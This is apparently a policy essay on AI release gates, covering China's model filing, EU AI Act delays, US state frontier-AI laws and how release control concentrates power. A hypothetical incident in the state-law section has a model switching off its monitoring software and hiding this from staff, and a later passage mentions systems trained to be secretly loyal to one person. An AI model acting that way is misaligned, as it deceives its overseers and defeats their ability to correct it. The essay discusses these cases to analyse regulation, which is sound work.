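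Reviews in Beijing have become faster. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the city cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-to-one guidance. The city has since opened four service stations that check application documents and offer free advice. Qianlong's *259 Models Filed, Over 1.4 Billion Daily Calls* (2026) quotes a city official who wants to let these stations register applications themselves, with spot checks by the city. Their annual appraisals would then include the number and quality of the products they register. That would give staff a reason to approve products, whereas reviewers are usually biased towards delay.

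The review doesn't seem to have stopped companies from entering the market. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. Demand has grown too. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports 602 million users in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. Chinese models have also stayed close to the best American ones. However, the review covers services for the public in China, so it needn't delay research or sales abroad.

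None of these numbers measures what would have happened without the review. The regulator lists the services that pass, but not how many it rejected, how many companies gave up, or which products nobody built because they seemed unlikely to pass. A company with a large legal team can also handle a two-month wait more easily than a start-up that is running out of money.

Foreign developers have found approval harder to get. In July 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked Chinese licences. Beijing didn't approve a foreign company's model until more than two years later. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) identifies it as the Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant, which uses a model from the Chinese company Douyin.

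Much of the control also comes after launch. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that the first stage of a national campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, over six times the number of services and applications that had passed the review by October. Not all of these products necessarily skipped the review, but the figure suggests that inspectors are still needed after launch even when there is a review before it.

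### How AI differs from medicines

A drug usually has one main use, which a trial can test, but a general-purpose model has thousands. The closest medical parallel is off-label prescribing, where a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues that the agency does more harm than good, cites this loosely regulated market as evidence. If an authority approved a general-purpose model for a few tested uses, nearly everything people did with it would be off-label.

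Models also become obsolete much faster than drugs. A two-month review takes up about 1% of the life of a drug that sells for 15 years, but a third of the life of a model that is replaced by a better one after six months. If testing takes longer than the gap between versions, the authority may approve a model that its developer no longer wants to release.

While users wait, they can usually keep using the previous version, which may be almost as good, so they don't lose a third of the benefits of AI. If every version waits two months, users are always two months of improvement behind. That may be minor for someone who uses AI to draft emails, but it could be much more serious for a hospital whose attackers already have the newer model.

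Unlike an approved drug, a hosted model can be changed overnight, so the authority has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review. Developers update their models constantly, but in September and October 2026 the Chinese regulator recorded a change to the filed details of only one service. Many updates probably never go through the published procedure. This keeps delays short, but users may be talking to a model quite different from the one that passed review.

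The possible harm from AI also varies far more than the harm from drugs. A dangerous drug mainly injures the people who take it, but someone can use a model to attack people who have never used it, perhaps in many places at once. If H is large enough, a gate could do more good than harm even if it held back most harmless models. Peltzman's estimate can't show whether it would, because it covers ordinary medicines and leaves out safety. It is more relevant to the many AI applications whose worst likely result is wasted money.

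## Coordinating when AI rules take effect

A sensible AI rule can fail because it starts at the wrong time. A government can tell a company to hold back a product until June, but it can't decide when other countries' laws take effect. If one country starts reviewing chatbots a year before its neighbour does, some developers may launch in the neighbouring country instead. If a country requires reviews before anyone has worked out how to check a chatbot, even willing companies can't comply.

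### Races between regulators

Governments can compete over rules in two opposite ways. In a regulatory race to the bottom, each government weakens or postpones its rules to attract companies or to avoid losing them to more lenient places, so the rules tend to be too weak or too late. In a race to regulate first, each government hurries to pass a law before the others, because later lawmakers often copy the first serious law and companies that have adapted to it would rather not adapt again. Laws passed in this hurry tend to be badly thought through.

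Different start dates also encourage forum shopping, the search for the authority most likely to give the desired answer, because the most lenient place may be the one whose law hasn't taken effect yet.

Whether companies then move depends on how long the gap lasts and whom the rule covers. Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $3 million a year and moving abroad costs $5 million. If the neighbouring country's rule starts one year later, moving would save $3 million, so the company stays. If the gap is two years, moving would save $6 million, so the company leaves. But if the rule covers everyone who has users in the country, moving the office saves nothing, because the company could avoid the rule only by giving up its customers there. Staggered dates are therefore a bigger problem for rules about training or internal use, which companies can do anywhere, than for rules about releasing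 products to the public.

Staggering has an advantage too, because later regulators can see how the first law works out. Suppose ten states are considering the same untried rule. Each state that adopts it gains 5 a year if it works and loses 10 a year if it doesn't. If the chance of failure is 40%, ten states that adopt the rule together can expect to lose 10 in the first year. If one state goes first, the expected loss is only 1, and the other nine can still adopt the rule a year later if it has worked. If the chance of failure is 20%, the states can expect to gain 20 in the first year by adopting the rule together, but only 2 if nine of them wait. So it makes sense to stagger a rule that could easily turn out badly, provided the first state's results are visible before the others have to decide.

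### One international body or many

A single body could help avoid badly timed rules by setting the dates for everyone. Cihon and colleagues weigh six considerations for and against an international AI body of this kind, using the history of other international regimes.

Political power is one argument for central control. The World Trade Organization is so influential that environmental treaty negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. No environmental body has comparable authority, which is partly why the conflict over hydrofluorocarbons lasted decades. An AI body with that much influence could discourage governments from postponing their rules to attract developers.

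Centralisation can also make it cheaper to take part. Environmental agreements often overlap, and each may have its own meetings, reports and secretariat. Poorer countries and charities struggle to keep up with them all. In AI, each separate body also needs machine learning experts, who are scarce and expensive.

Slowness is a drawback of a central body. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. For an AI treaty to be in force by the end of 2026 on Kyoto's schedule, negotiators would have had to start in late 2015, around when OpenAI was founded.

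A central body may also be brittle, failing instead of adapting when conditions change or an interest group gains control. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. Lobbying is easier when there is only one institution to win over. But having many institutions doesn't fully solve this, because only rich companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

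Countries also have to choose between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules), and in the Paris Agreement they chose breadth. Smaller, looser arrangements sometimes reach countries that a demanding treaty can't. Some scholars think the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate helped by getting non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol didn't bind.

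Forum shopping and policy coordination can count for or against centralisation, depending on how well governments design the central body. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners also changed forums to obtain a treaty banning landmines. The World Trade Organization keeps trade rules consistent, but it grew out of an earlier agreement and many regional treaties that merged over decades. Separate regimes can therefore organise themselves, given time. Cihon and colleagues think brittleness also depends mostly on design, because a treaty can include expiry dates or scheduled renegotiation.

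These cases are illustrations, and others might support a different conclusion. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the trade regime may also owe its power more to American support than to its structure. The evidence on speed seems most relevant to start dates, because a body that needs years to reach agreement can't do much about models that are obsolete within months. A few governments could probably move much faster if they only wanted to agree on a common reporting deadline.

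### The EU AI Act's moving dates

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, has the same start dates in all 27 member states, so a company can't gain time by moving from Berlin to Dublin. The dates vary by type of system. The table follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
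| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines for their providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | Newly added bans, and a duty to mark AI-generated content for some systems already on the market |
| August 2, 2027 | Duty of each member state to have a supervised testing scheme |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants |
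| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as lifts |

The last two dates are new. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amending law, lists delays of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. The law did not roll back any rules already in force, so those rules still apply to the general-purpose models that most worry supporters of release gates.

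The main reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that turn general legal duties into requirements an engineer can check. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations to write them. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to start, and the rest were still unfinished.

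The change took effect only six days before the original start date. By mid-May, the EU's governments had promised to accept the Parliament's text, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates their final approval to June 29. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law was published on July 24 and took effect three days later.

The late postponement left companies that had spent money to be ready for August 2026 worse off than those that had bet on a delay, so companies now have less reason to prepare early for December 2027. Koh and Sanguanmoo's time-consistent cap is meant to avoid this problem of firms expecting the regulator to give way.

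The Commission originally proposed starting the rules a set number of months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. The final law has only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the rules may again take effect before the standards are ready. Commey's suggestion of tying a release to milestones raises the same choice between a fixed date and a milestone for products. With rules, companies that help write the standards could also delay a milestone by working slowly.

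In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because Brussels gave itself more time without easing what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. The delay does address the missing standards, which would have caused trouble even for a lenient rule, but it doesn't fix a rule that is too strict. Raposo also notes that officials presented the changes as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness. The postponement may therefore have been partly a step in a regulatory race to the bottom, although the missing standards were reason enough for it.

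### One incident under three state laws

AI rules take effect on different dates in different American states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both start on January 1, 2027, but Illinois won't require safety frameworks or outside audits until 2028. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

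Suppose that at 9 am on Monday, March 1, 2027, one of these large developers finds good evidence that a model working inside the company has been switching off the software that monitors it and hiding this from staff. Nobody is hurt, but the behaviour makes a catastrophe much more likely. These laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The behaviour is a "critical safety incident" in all three states because it didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. An internal investigation confirms the finding on Friday morning.

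| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline, counted from Monday | March 16 | 9 am on March 4 | 9 am on March 4 |
| First official summary that could include it | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

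Some of these deadlines leave room for argument. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the company 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. If the company could choose between these starting points, its deadline would move to the following Monday. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts only from reasonable belief. California gives the company 15 days from when it discovers the incident. A bold lawyer might argue that this happened on Friday, which would give the company until March 20. Under any of the three laws, if the model had put lives in immediate danger, the company would have had to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

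The company would probably send everyone much the same report on Thursday, since there is little point in withholding from California what it has already told New York. The strictest deadline would then become the national one. Moving out of these states wouldn't help. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there. If the company had discovered the same behaviour in early December 2026, it would have had to report only to California.

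Lawyers disagree about the overall result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect set a national standard. The second description fits incident reports better, because a company that meets the 72-hour deadline and notifies all four offices has very little else to reconcile.

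The Illinois audits go beyond what the other states require. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company will check whether it has followed its published safety framework, including its procedures for responding to incidents. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If the company in the March 2027 example ignored its own procedures, an auditor would not yet have a framework under Illinois law to check its conduct against.

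All three laws require a developer to publish information about a new model by the day it releases it, but none lets officials stop the release because the model is dangerous. The penalties are also light. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first failure to report an incident is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

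### Copying a law before its results are in

California passed its law first, and the others built on it. New York's governor reportedly threatened to replace the legislature's whole bill with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise used much of that text but kept some of New York's own provisions. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

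Cihon and colleagues suggest watching three things before creating a central body: whether existing bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. The states do fairly well on all three. Their laws don't conflict, New York deliberately matched its law to California's, and Illinois added the audits that both had left out.

But New York and Illinois could only copy California's wording, because there was hardly any experience with California's law to learn from. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, less than three months after California's law took effect, and Illinois followed in July. California's first summary of reported incidents isn't due until January 1, 2027, according to the state's list of *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The other two laws take effect the same day. So the states have had the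 main disadvantage of staggered dates, a year in which incidents had to be reported only to California officials, without yet getting much of the benefit.

They can still learn later, since New York's new office may write detailed rules, and both it and the Illinois agency must include any recommended changes to the law in their annual reports. How much they learn depends on what they share. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, and their annual summaries will contain only anonymous totals. That protects companies that report honestly, but a regulator elsewhere can't learn much from those totals about why a model escaped its monitoring. New York's office may pass full reports to other government bodies, and doing so routinely would probably help more than waiting another year.

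### The federal attempt to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national approach. An early attempt in Congress failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

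A national rule would give every state the same start date and spare developers from having to follow fifty legislatures. This advantage is modest at present, because three similar laws that start within a year of each other are not hard to follow. It would grow if twenty more states each added a special audit or a different deadline. But overriding the state laws without passing a federal one would solve the timing problem only because there would be no rules left to coordinate.

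New York and Illinois have prepared for a more orderly handover to federal rules. New York's office may decide that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as its own, and a developer could then follow the federal rule and send the state copies of its reports. Illinois goes further by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of its entire law, if that standard also requires independent audits. The voluntary federal framework that officials finished in the summer is unlikely to qualify, because Illinois must name any accepted federal document on its website and the framework is still secret. This arrangement avoids a gap between the two rules because the state's requirement continues until a federal equivalent exists.

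### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Coordination between countries is at a much earlier stage. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

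The Paris Call asks for less than the American state laws do, and the two countries with the strongest AI companies still stayed out. If the incident in the earlier example happened at OpenAI, the company would have promised to alert the other signers, but with no deadline. If it happened at Google, the Paris Call wouldn't apply, although the company would still have to report to California, New York and Illinois. The shared alerts could become useful if the signers agreed on a deadline and a common form. The three state laws require nearly identical incident reports, which would be an obvious starting point.

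Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). Kyoto and the Uruguay Round suggest that a year is far too short for a binding treaty among nearly 200 countries, but it might be enough for a statement of principles or a common definition of a serious incident.

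Countries that do want binding rules could agree that these start only once enough governments have joined, so that nobody has to go first. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, needed 55 countries to ratify it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol couldn't start without Russia, which took until late 2004 to ratify. An AI treaty could use each country's share of the world's AI computing power instead of emissions. But to stop developers from moving to countries outside the treaty, the threshold would have to be high enough to require both the United States and China, and either of them could then delay the start for everyone.

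## How control over releases concentrates power

Anyone whose consent is needed can ask for something in return. In May 2004, while the Kyoto Protocol was waiting for Russia, the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. A body that can block AI releases would have similar leverage over every developer in its territory. The argument that this gives it too much power rests on four premises:

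- The gatekeeper, and anyone it favours, can use new models before other people can.
- It can trade its permission for concessions that have nothing to do with safety.
- The people best placed to expose an abuse need its permission themselves.
- The resulting advantage may be hard to reverse.

These problems are worse together, because an abuse that nobody reports can last long enough to become permanent.

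### Early access before an election

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example. Before an election, the Trump administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, with early access to the latest models, and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

A model that is a month ahead of the public one is usually only slightly better, but a slight advantage can decide a close election. Suppose each party uses AI to write to the same million undecided voters in one state. If the Democrats win over 1% of them and the Republicans, using a newer model, win over 1.1%, the Republicans gain 1,000 more votes than the Democrats. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

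A covered frontier model is by definition good at hacking, so it might help even more with security. The Republicans could find and fix flaws in their systems while the Democrats' systems stayed exposed. There is a good reason to give a political party early access, however. Russian hackers stole the Democrats' emails in 2016, and a defender-first window ought to protect such targets. The abuse would be helping only one party, which outsiders can't detect unless they know who the partners are.

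There is no public evidence that either party got early access before the midterm elections of November 2026. But officials hadn't published the list of partners or explained how they chose them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of organisations with access in August at roughly 100.

The government can also use the models itself. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the executive order never states what the 30 days of government access are for, or whether it ends afterwards. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, one concern was whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The government would therefore have been competing for access with organisations,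 such as hospitals, whose access it wanted to control.

A gatekeeper that tested models in isolation and used them for nothing else wouldn't have this advantage. The American framework may impose these limits. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was expected to cover confidentiality and the risk of misuse by insiders, but the public can't check whether it does.

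### Permission in exchange for favours

An official who can delay a release can demand something in return for not delaying it. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $10 million a day, and an official can hold it up for 30 days. The developer would be better off giving up anything worth less than $300 million to avoid the delay. If a court would end the delay after ten days, that limit falls to $100 million. It falls further if rivals have to wait too, because fewer customers would leave in the meantime. Much of the official's leverage therefore comes from being able to delay one company and not another.

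In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) expects the conditions for approval to change over time. One administration might ask a developer to show that its model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress also worries about secret demands about content, since President Trump has already signed an order against "woke AI".

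Critics accuse the Trump administration of similar trades outside AI. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Law Firm Deals at Issue as Watchdog Sues DOJ for Details* (2025) reports that nine major law firms made deals with the White House and pledged nearly $1 billion in free legal services. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Our lawsuits* describes a suit accusing Paramount's leaders of trading editorial independence for official favour while the company was buying Warner Bros. Discovery. The foundation is one of the groups bringing the case. If the allegation is true, the Paramount case is the closer parallel to AI, because officials review large mergers before they happen.

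A developer can respond to such pressure by going to court. Four law firms that the president had targeted did this, and trial judges ruled for them in 2025. But a law firm can survive several months of litigation, while a developer whose model will be obsolete in six months gains much less from a win that takes three months.

The publicly known facts about the American interventions in AI don't fit the pattern well. Anthropic's two known concessions over Fable and Mythos were a new filter and earlier access for officials, and both concern safety. In August the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its supply-chain designation, so it probably hadn't given way in that dispute to get its models back.

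Still, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government had acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company. That doubt could help an official who wants favours, because other developers may offer them without being asked.

Some concessions would also do good. A gatekeeper might approve a model sooner if the developer offered it free to rural hospitals, and many people would welcome that. But the gatekeeper would then be spending the developer's money on a cause that no legislature had voted for.

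### Who would report an abuse

Developers know the most about what a gatekeeper asks of them, but they need its approval for their next model. A trusted partner that complains might lose its early access.

Control over releases doesn't always keep companies quiet. Anthropic criticised the June directive within hours, and OpenAI objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 while it was still waiting for officials to lift them. But both had to explain to customers why a model wasn't available. A private request is easier to hide, and OpenAI hasn't publicly described the "many changes" it made during its talks with officials.

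Officials also told the government's own experts at CAISI to pause their public reports on AI models while officials carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* notes that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so few could learn enough about the classified tests to notice a misuse.

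Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework, contrasts this secrecy with what followed the intrusion at Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI had invited the two groups, so their work also depended on permission. But outsiders could compare two detailed accounts of the same events, which they can't do for any of the government's reviews.

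Protect Democracy adds that secrecy weakens Congress and the courts, since a judge can't review a decision that nobody can identify. This seems the best-supported part of the argument that control over releases concentrates power. Companies may complain about decisions that hurt them, but hardly anyone who knows about a favour has a motive to complain about it.

### Whether the advantage lasts

A party that gets a model a month before its rivals keeps whatever it wins in that month, including an election, even after the rivals get the model too.

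Even a small bias in release timing can also do a lot of damage if it recurs and nobody corrects it. Suppose two equally good developers each spend a fixed share of this year's sales on next year's models, and their sales depend on their spending and on how many months their best model is available. If the gatekeeper holds the same developer back for two months every year, that company's sales fall by a further sixth each year relative to its rival's, and after five years they are only 40% as large. Real markets are less mechanical, and investors could make up the difference.

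Governments sometimes give up this kind of power, but they can easily take it back. President Trump dropped his predecessor's AI order within hours of taking office, which counts against Loesel's view that a choke point set up with good intentions will inevitably become a political tool for a later administration. But Trump's own officials later planned reviews that Loesel considers more intrusive than that order.

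Congress also has some leverage. According to Protect Democracy, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse appears to depend on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official had admitted that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress could therefore have weakened this part of the system by letting the law expire.

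Power can be objectionable even if nobody abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, however kindly that person behaves. On this view, a hospital that keeps its AI tools only because officials choose not to withdraw them is worse off than one with a legal right to them.

Great power may also change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on the goodwill of others, and someone whom nobody can punish or replace loses that reason. A release authority that answers to voters and courts would be much easier to punish or replace than a project that could overpower every rival.

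### Merging the Western projects

The most detailed analysis of centralisation and power is about that stronger case. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2024, asked whether Western countries should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. They looked at how a single project would affect the race to build AGI, the concentration of power and information security, which here mostly means preventing the theft of model weights.

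Merging Western AI companies into a single project would end the race between them. But teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could give the United States a bigger lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. And if American leaders had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to slow down later.

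The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks merging projects is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is highly skilled and would have a stronger motive to steal.

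If a single project replaced competing AI companies and controlled releases, no rival would remain with both the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to report it. Without competition, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have to use weaker ones. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other, because officials would no longer divide their attention between several companies.

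In the worst case, insiders could use the project to seize control of the country. They could keep the strongest systems to themselves, or train them to be secretly loyal to one person. Few outsiders would be able to find out. The project could reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But it might stop doing this once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

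Hadshar and Davidson mainly conclude that nobody should be confident that merging AI projects would be good. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, because they expect a large increase in concentrated power and only small or uncertain benefits elsewhere. They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, it might be possible to make only a single project secure enough, or regulation might fail to slow the separate companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who put it at 50% might accept much more concentrated power to reduce it.

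They don't think a merger is inevitable either. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if building AGI costs each project $50 billion and the total revenue is $120 billion, two projects can split the revenue and still make money, but three can't.

### What carries over to a release authority

An authority that controls releases but builds nothing would produce only some of these effects.

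| Effect of a single project | Effect of a release authority |
|---|---|
| Western companies stop racing to build AGI | They still race to build it, though perhaps not to release it |
| No Western rival can expose misconduct | Rivals remain, but need the authority's permission |
| Insiders alone have the best systems | Officials see them early, but so do the developers |
| The public gets weaker AI | The public gets weaker AI during each delay |
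| The government is tied to one project | The government has leverage over every company |
| Thieves have fewer targets | Thieves have as many targets, or one more |

The last row depends on how officials test a model. If they use it on the developer's own computers, the weights stay there. If they take a copy, thieves could steal the weights from a second place, and any list of unpatched flaws would be worth stealing too.

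A release authority therefore concentrates power less than a merger would, but it also provides almost none of the possible security benefit. It might even help catch secret loyalties by adding expert examiners from outside the company. Forethought itself suggests that several projects could avoid a dangerous race if they needed a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. So the arguments against merging the projects don't apply to every kind of central approval.

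In one respect, though, a release authority is easier to misuse than a single project. Merging projects into one would take a lot of money and planning, and everybody would notice, whereas Commerce took control of access to Fable and Mythos with one letter.

### The case for a public project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons to prefer public control. It considers a scenario in which AGI improves so quickly that the first project to build it could overpower every rival, including other countries. That project would be a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

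A private company would be a poor choice to control AI releases. Its AI would obey either the chief executive or the board and largest shareholders, who represent a small fraction of society. Corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, whereas democratic governments at least have experience doing so. If a company came close to building AGI, its government would probably take over anyway, but in a hurry and without involving allies.

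The note therefore argues that a project run by several democracies would be better, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because with one vote per person a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The members would also have to renegotiate this temporary arrangement after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and by then they might have AI to help them design something better.

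These recommendations are tentative. They describe what becomes more desirable if one takes the world-government scenario seriously, not what would be best overall. The note therefore conflicts with the 2024 analysis less than it seems to, since the note is mostly about who should be in charge if one project is going to dominate anyway. Its safeguard could also fail if one member hosts all the computers, because that member could ignore the others' votes once the AI was powerful enough.

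The scenario gives little direct support to a release authority, because an authority that builds nothing can't become a world government. But the point about company boards applies to releases. A board chosen by shareholders has no special claim to decide which campaign, bank or army gets a powerful tool first.

### How large companies can gain from a gate

Companies can also benefit from a release gate at the public's expense, even if every official is honest. The simplest way is through the cost of review. Suppose each review costs a company $5 million in staff time and testing. That is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25% for one that earns $20 million. The large company might willingly pay that to keep the small one out of the market.

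Review costs are so far a minor problem in the United States, where the framework reportedly covers only the most advanced models and exempts open weights. The summer's interventions also affected two market leaders. Review costs are a stronger objection to a system like China's, which also covers chatbots from small companies.

Another risk, according to Just Security, is that leading developers will use the government to protect their position. Because early access for trusted partners has no time limit, officials and a few companies could share control of a model indefinitely. The law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves to become partners. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, which Just Security interprets as an attempt to keep competitors out.

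OpenAI's request is weak evidence of that motive. A company that honestly feared a release race would ask for the same thing, because it would want its rivals to face the tests too. Support for rules that burdened newcomers heavily and OpenAI very little would be stronger evidence.

### The dispute over who had read the framework

Secret rules, even fair ones, favour the companies that have read them, because other companies cannot prepare for a review. On August 3, 2026, an official acknowledged that the White House's AI framework was unclassified but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark cited in Protect Democracy's complaint. Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day. The issue became a public dispute in September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*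 (2026), dated September 9, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that showing it only to the largest companies could put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. They also feared regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

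Reports differ on how exclusive the August meetings were. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. But Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, had reported on the day that "a variety of smaller companies" attended, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that participants discussed open-source models and included staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of such models.

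These accounts are compatible if a few small companies attended and most did not. There is no public list of participants, so we can't say that officials shut out small developers altogether, but it is much clearer that the largest ones got in. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names six companies with access to the details, the five that Forlini lists and Google. Nvidia is also a poor stand-in for a ten-person open-source laboratory, because it can afford a team of lawyers and mainly sells chips.

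The secrecy may also have weakened the review. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry worry that companies that hadn't been briefed would not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Democrats were still asking the administration for answers in October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

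National security doesn't require this much secrecy. De Mooy notes that American export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified. A company could therefore tell whether a rule applied to it without learning how to cheat the assessment.

Businesses besides AI developers can profit too. A bank with early access to a model could repair its systems before its competitors knew about the danger, and a security company could sell the same protection. Two leading AI companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so an investor could profit from knowing a release date in advance.

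Capture and abuse can reinforce each other. A company that owes its position to officials has a good reason not to report their abuses, and those officials have a good reason to protect its position.

### If there is no public gate

The strongest reply to these concerns is that if no public body controls access, a few companies will. Anthropic picked the first 50 or so organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and a hospital it left out had no legal right to appeal.

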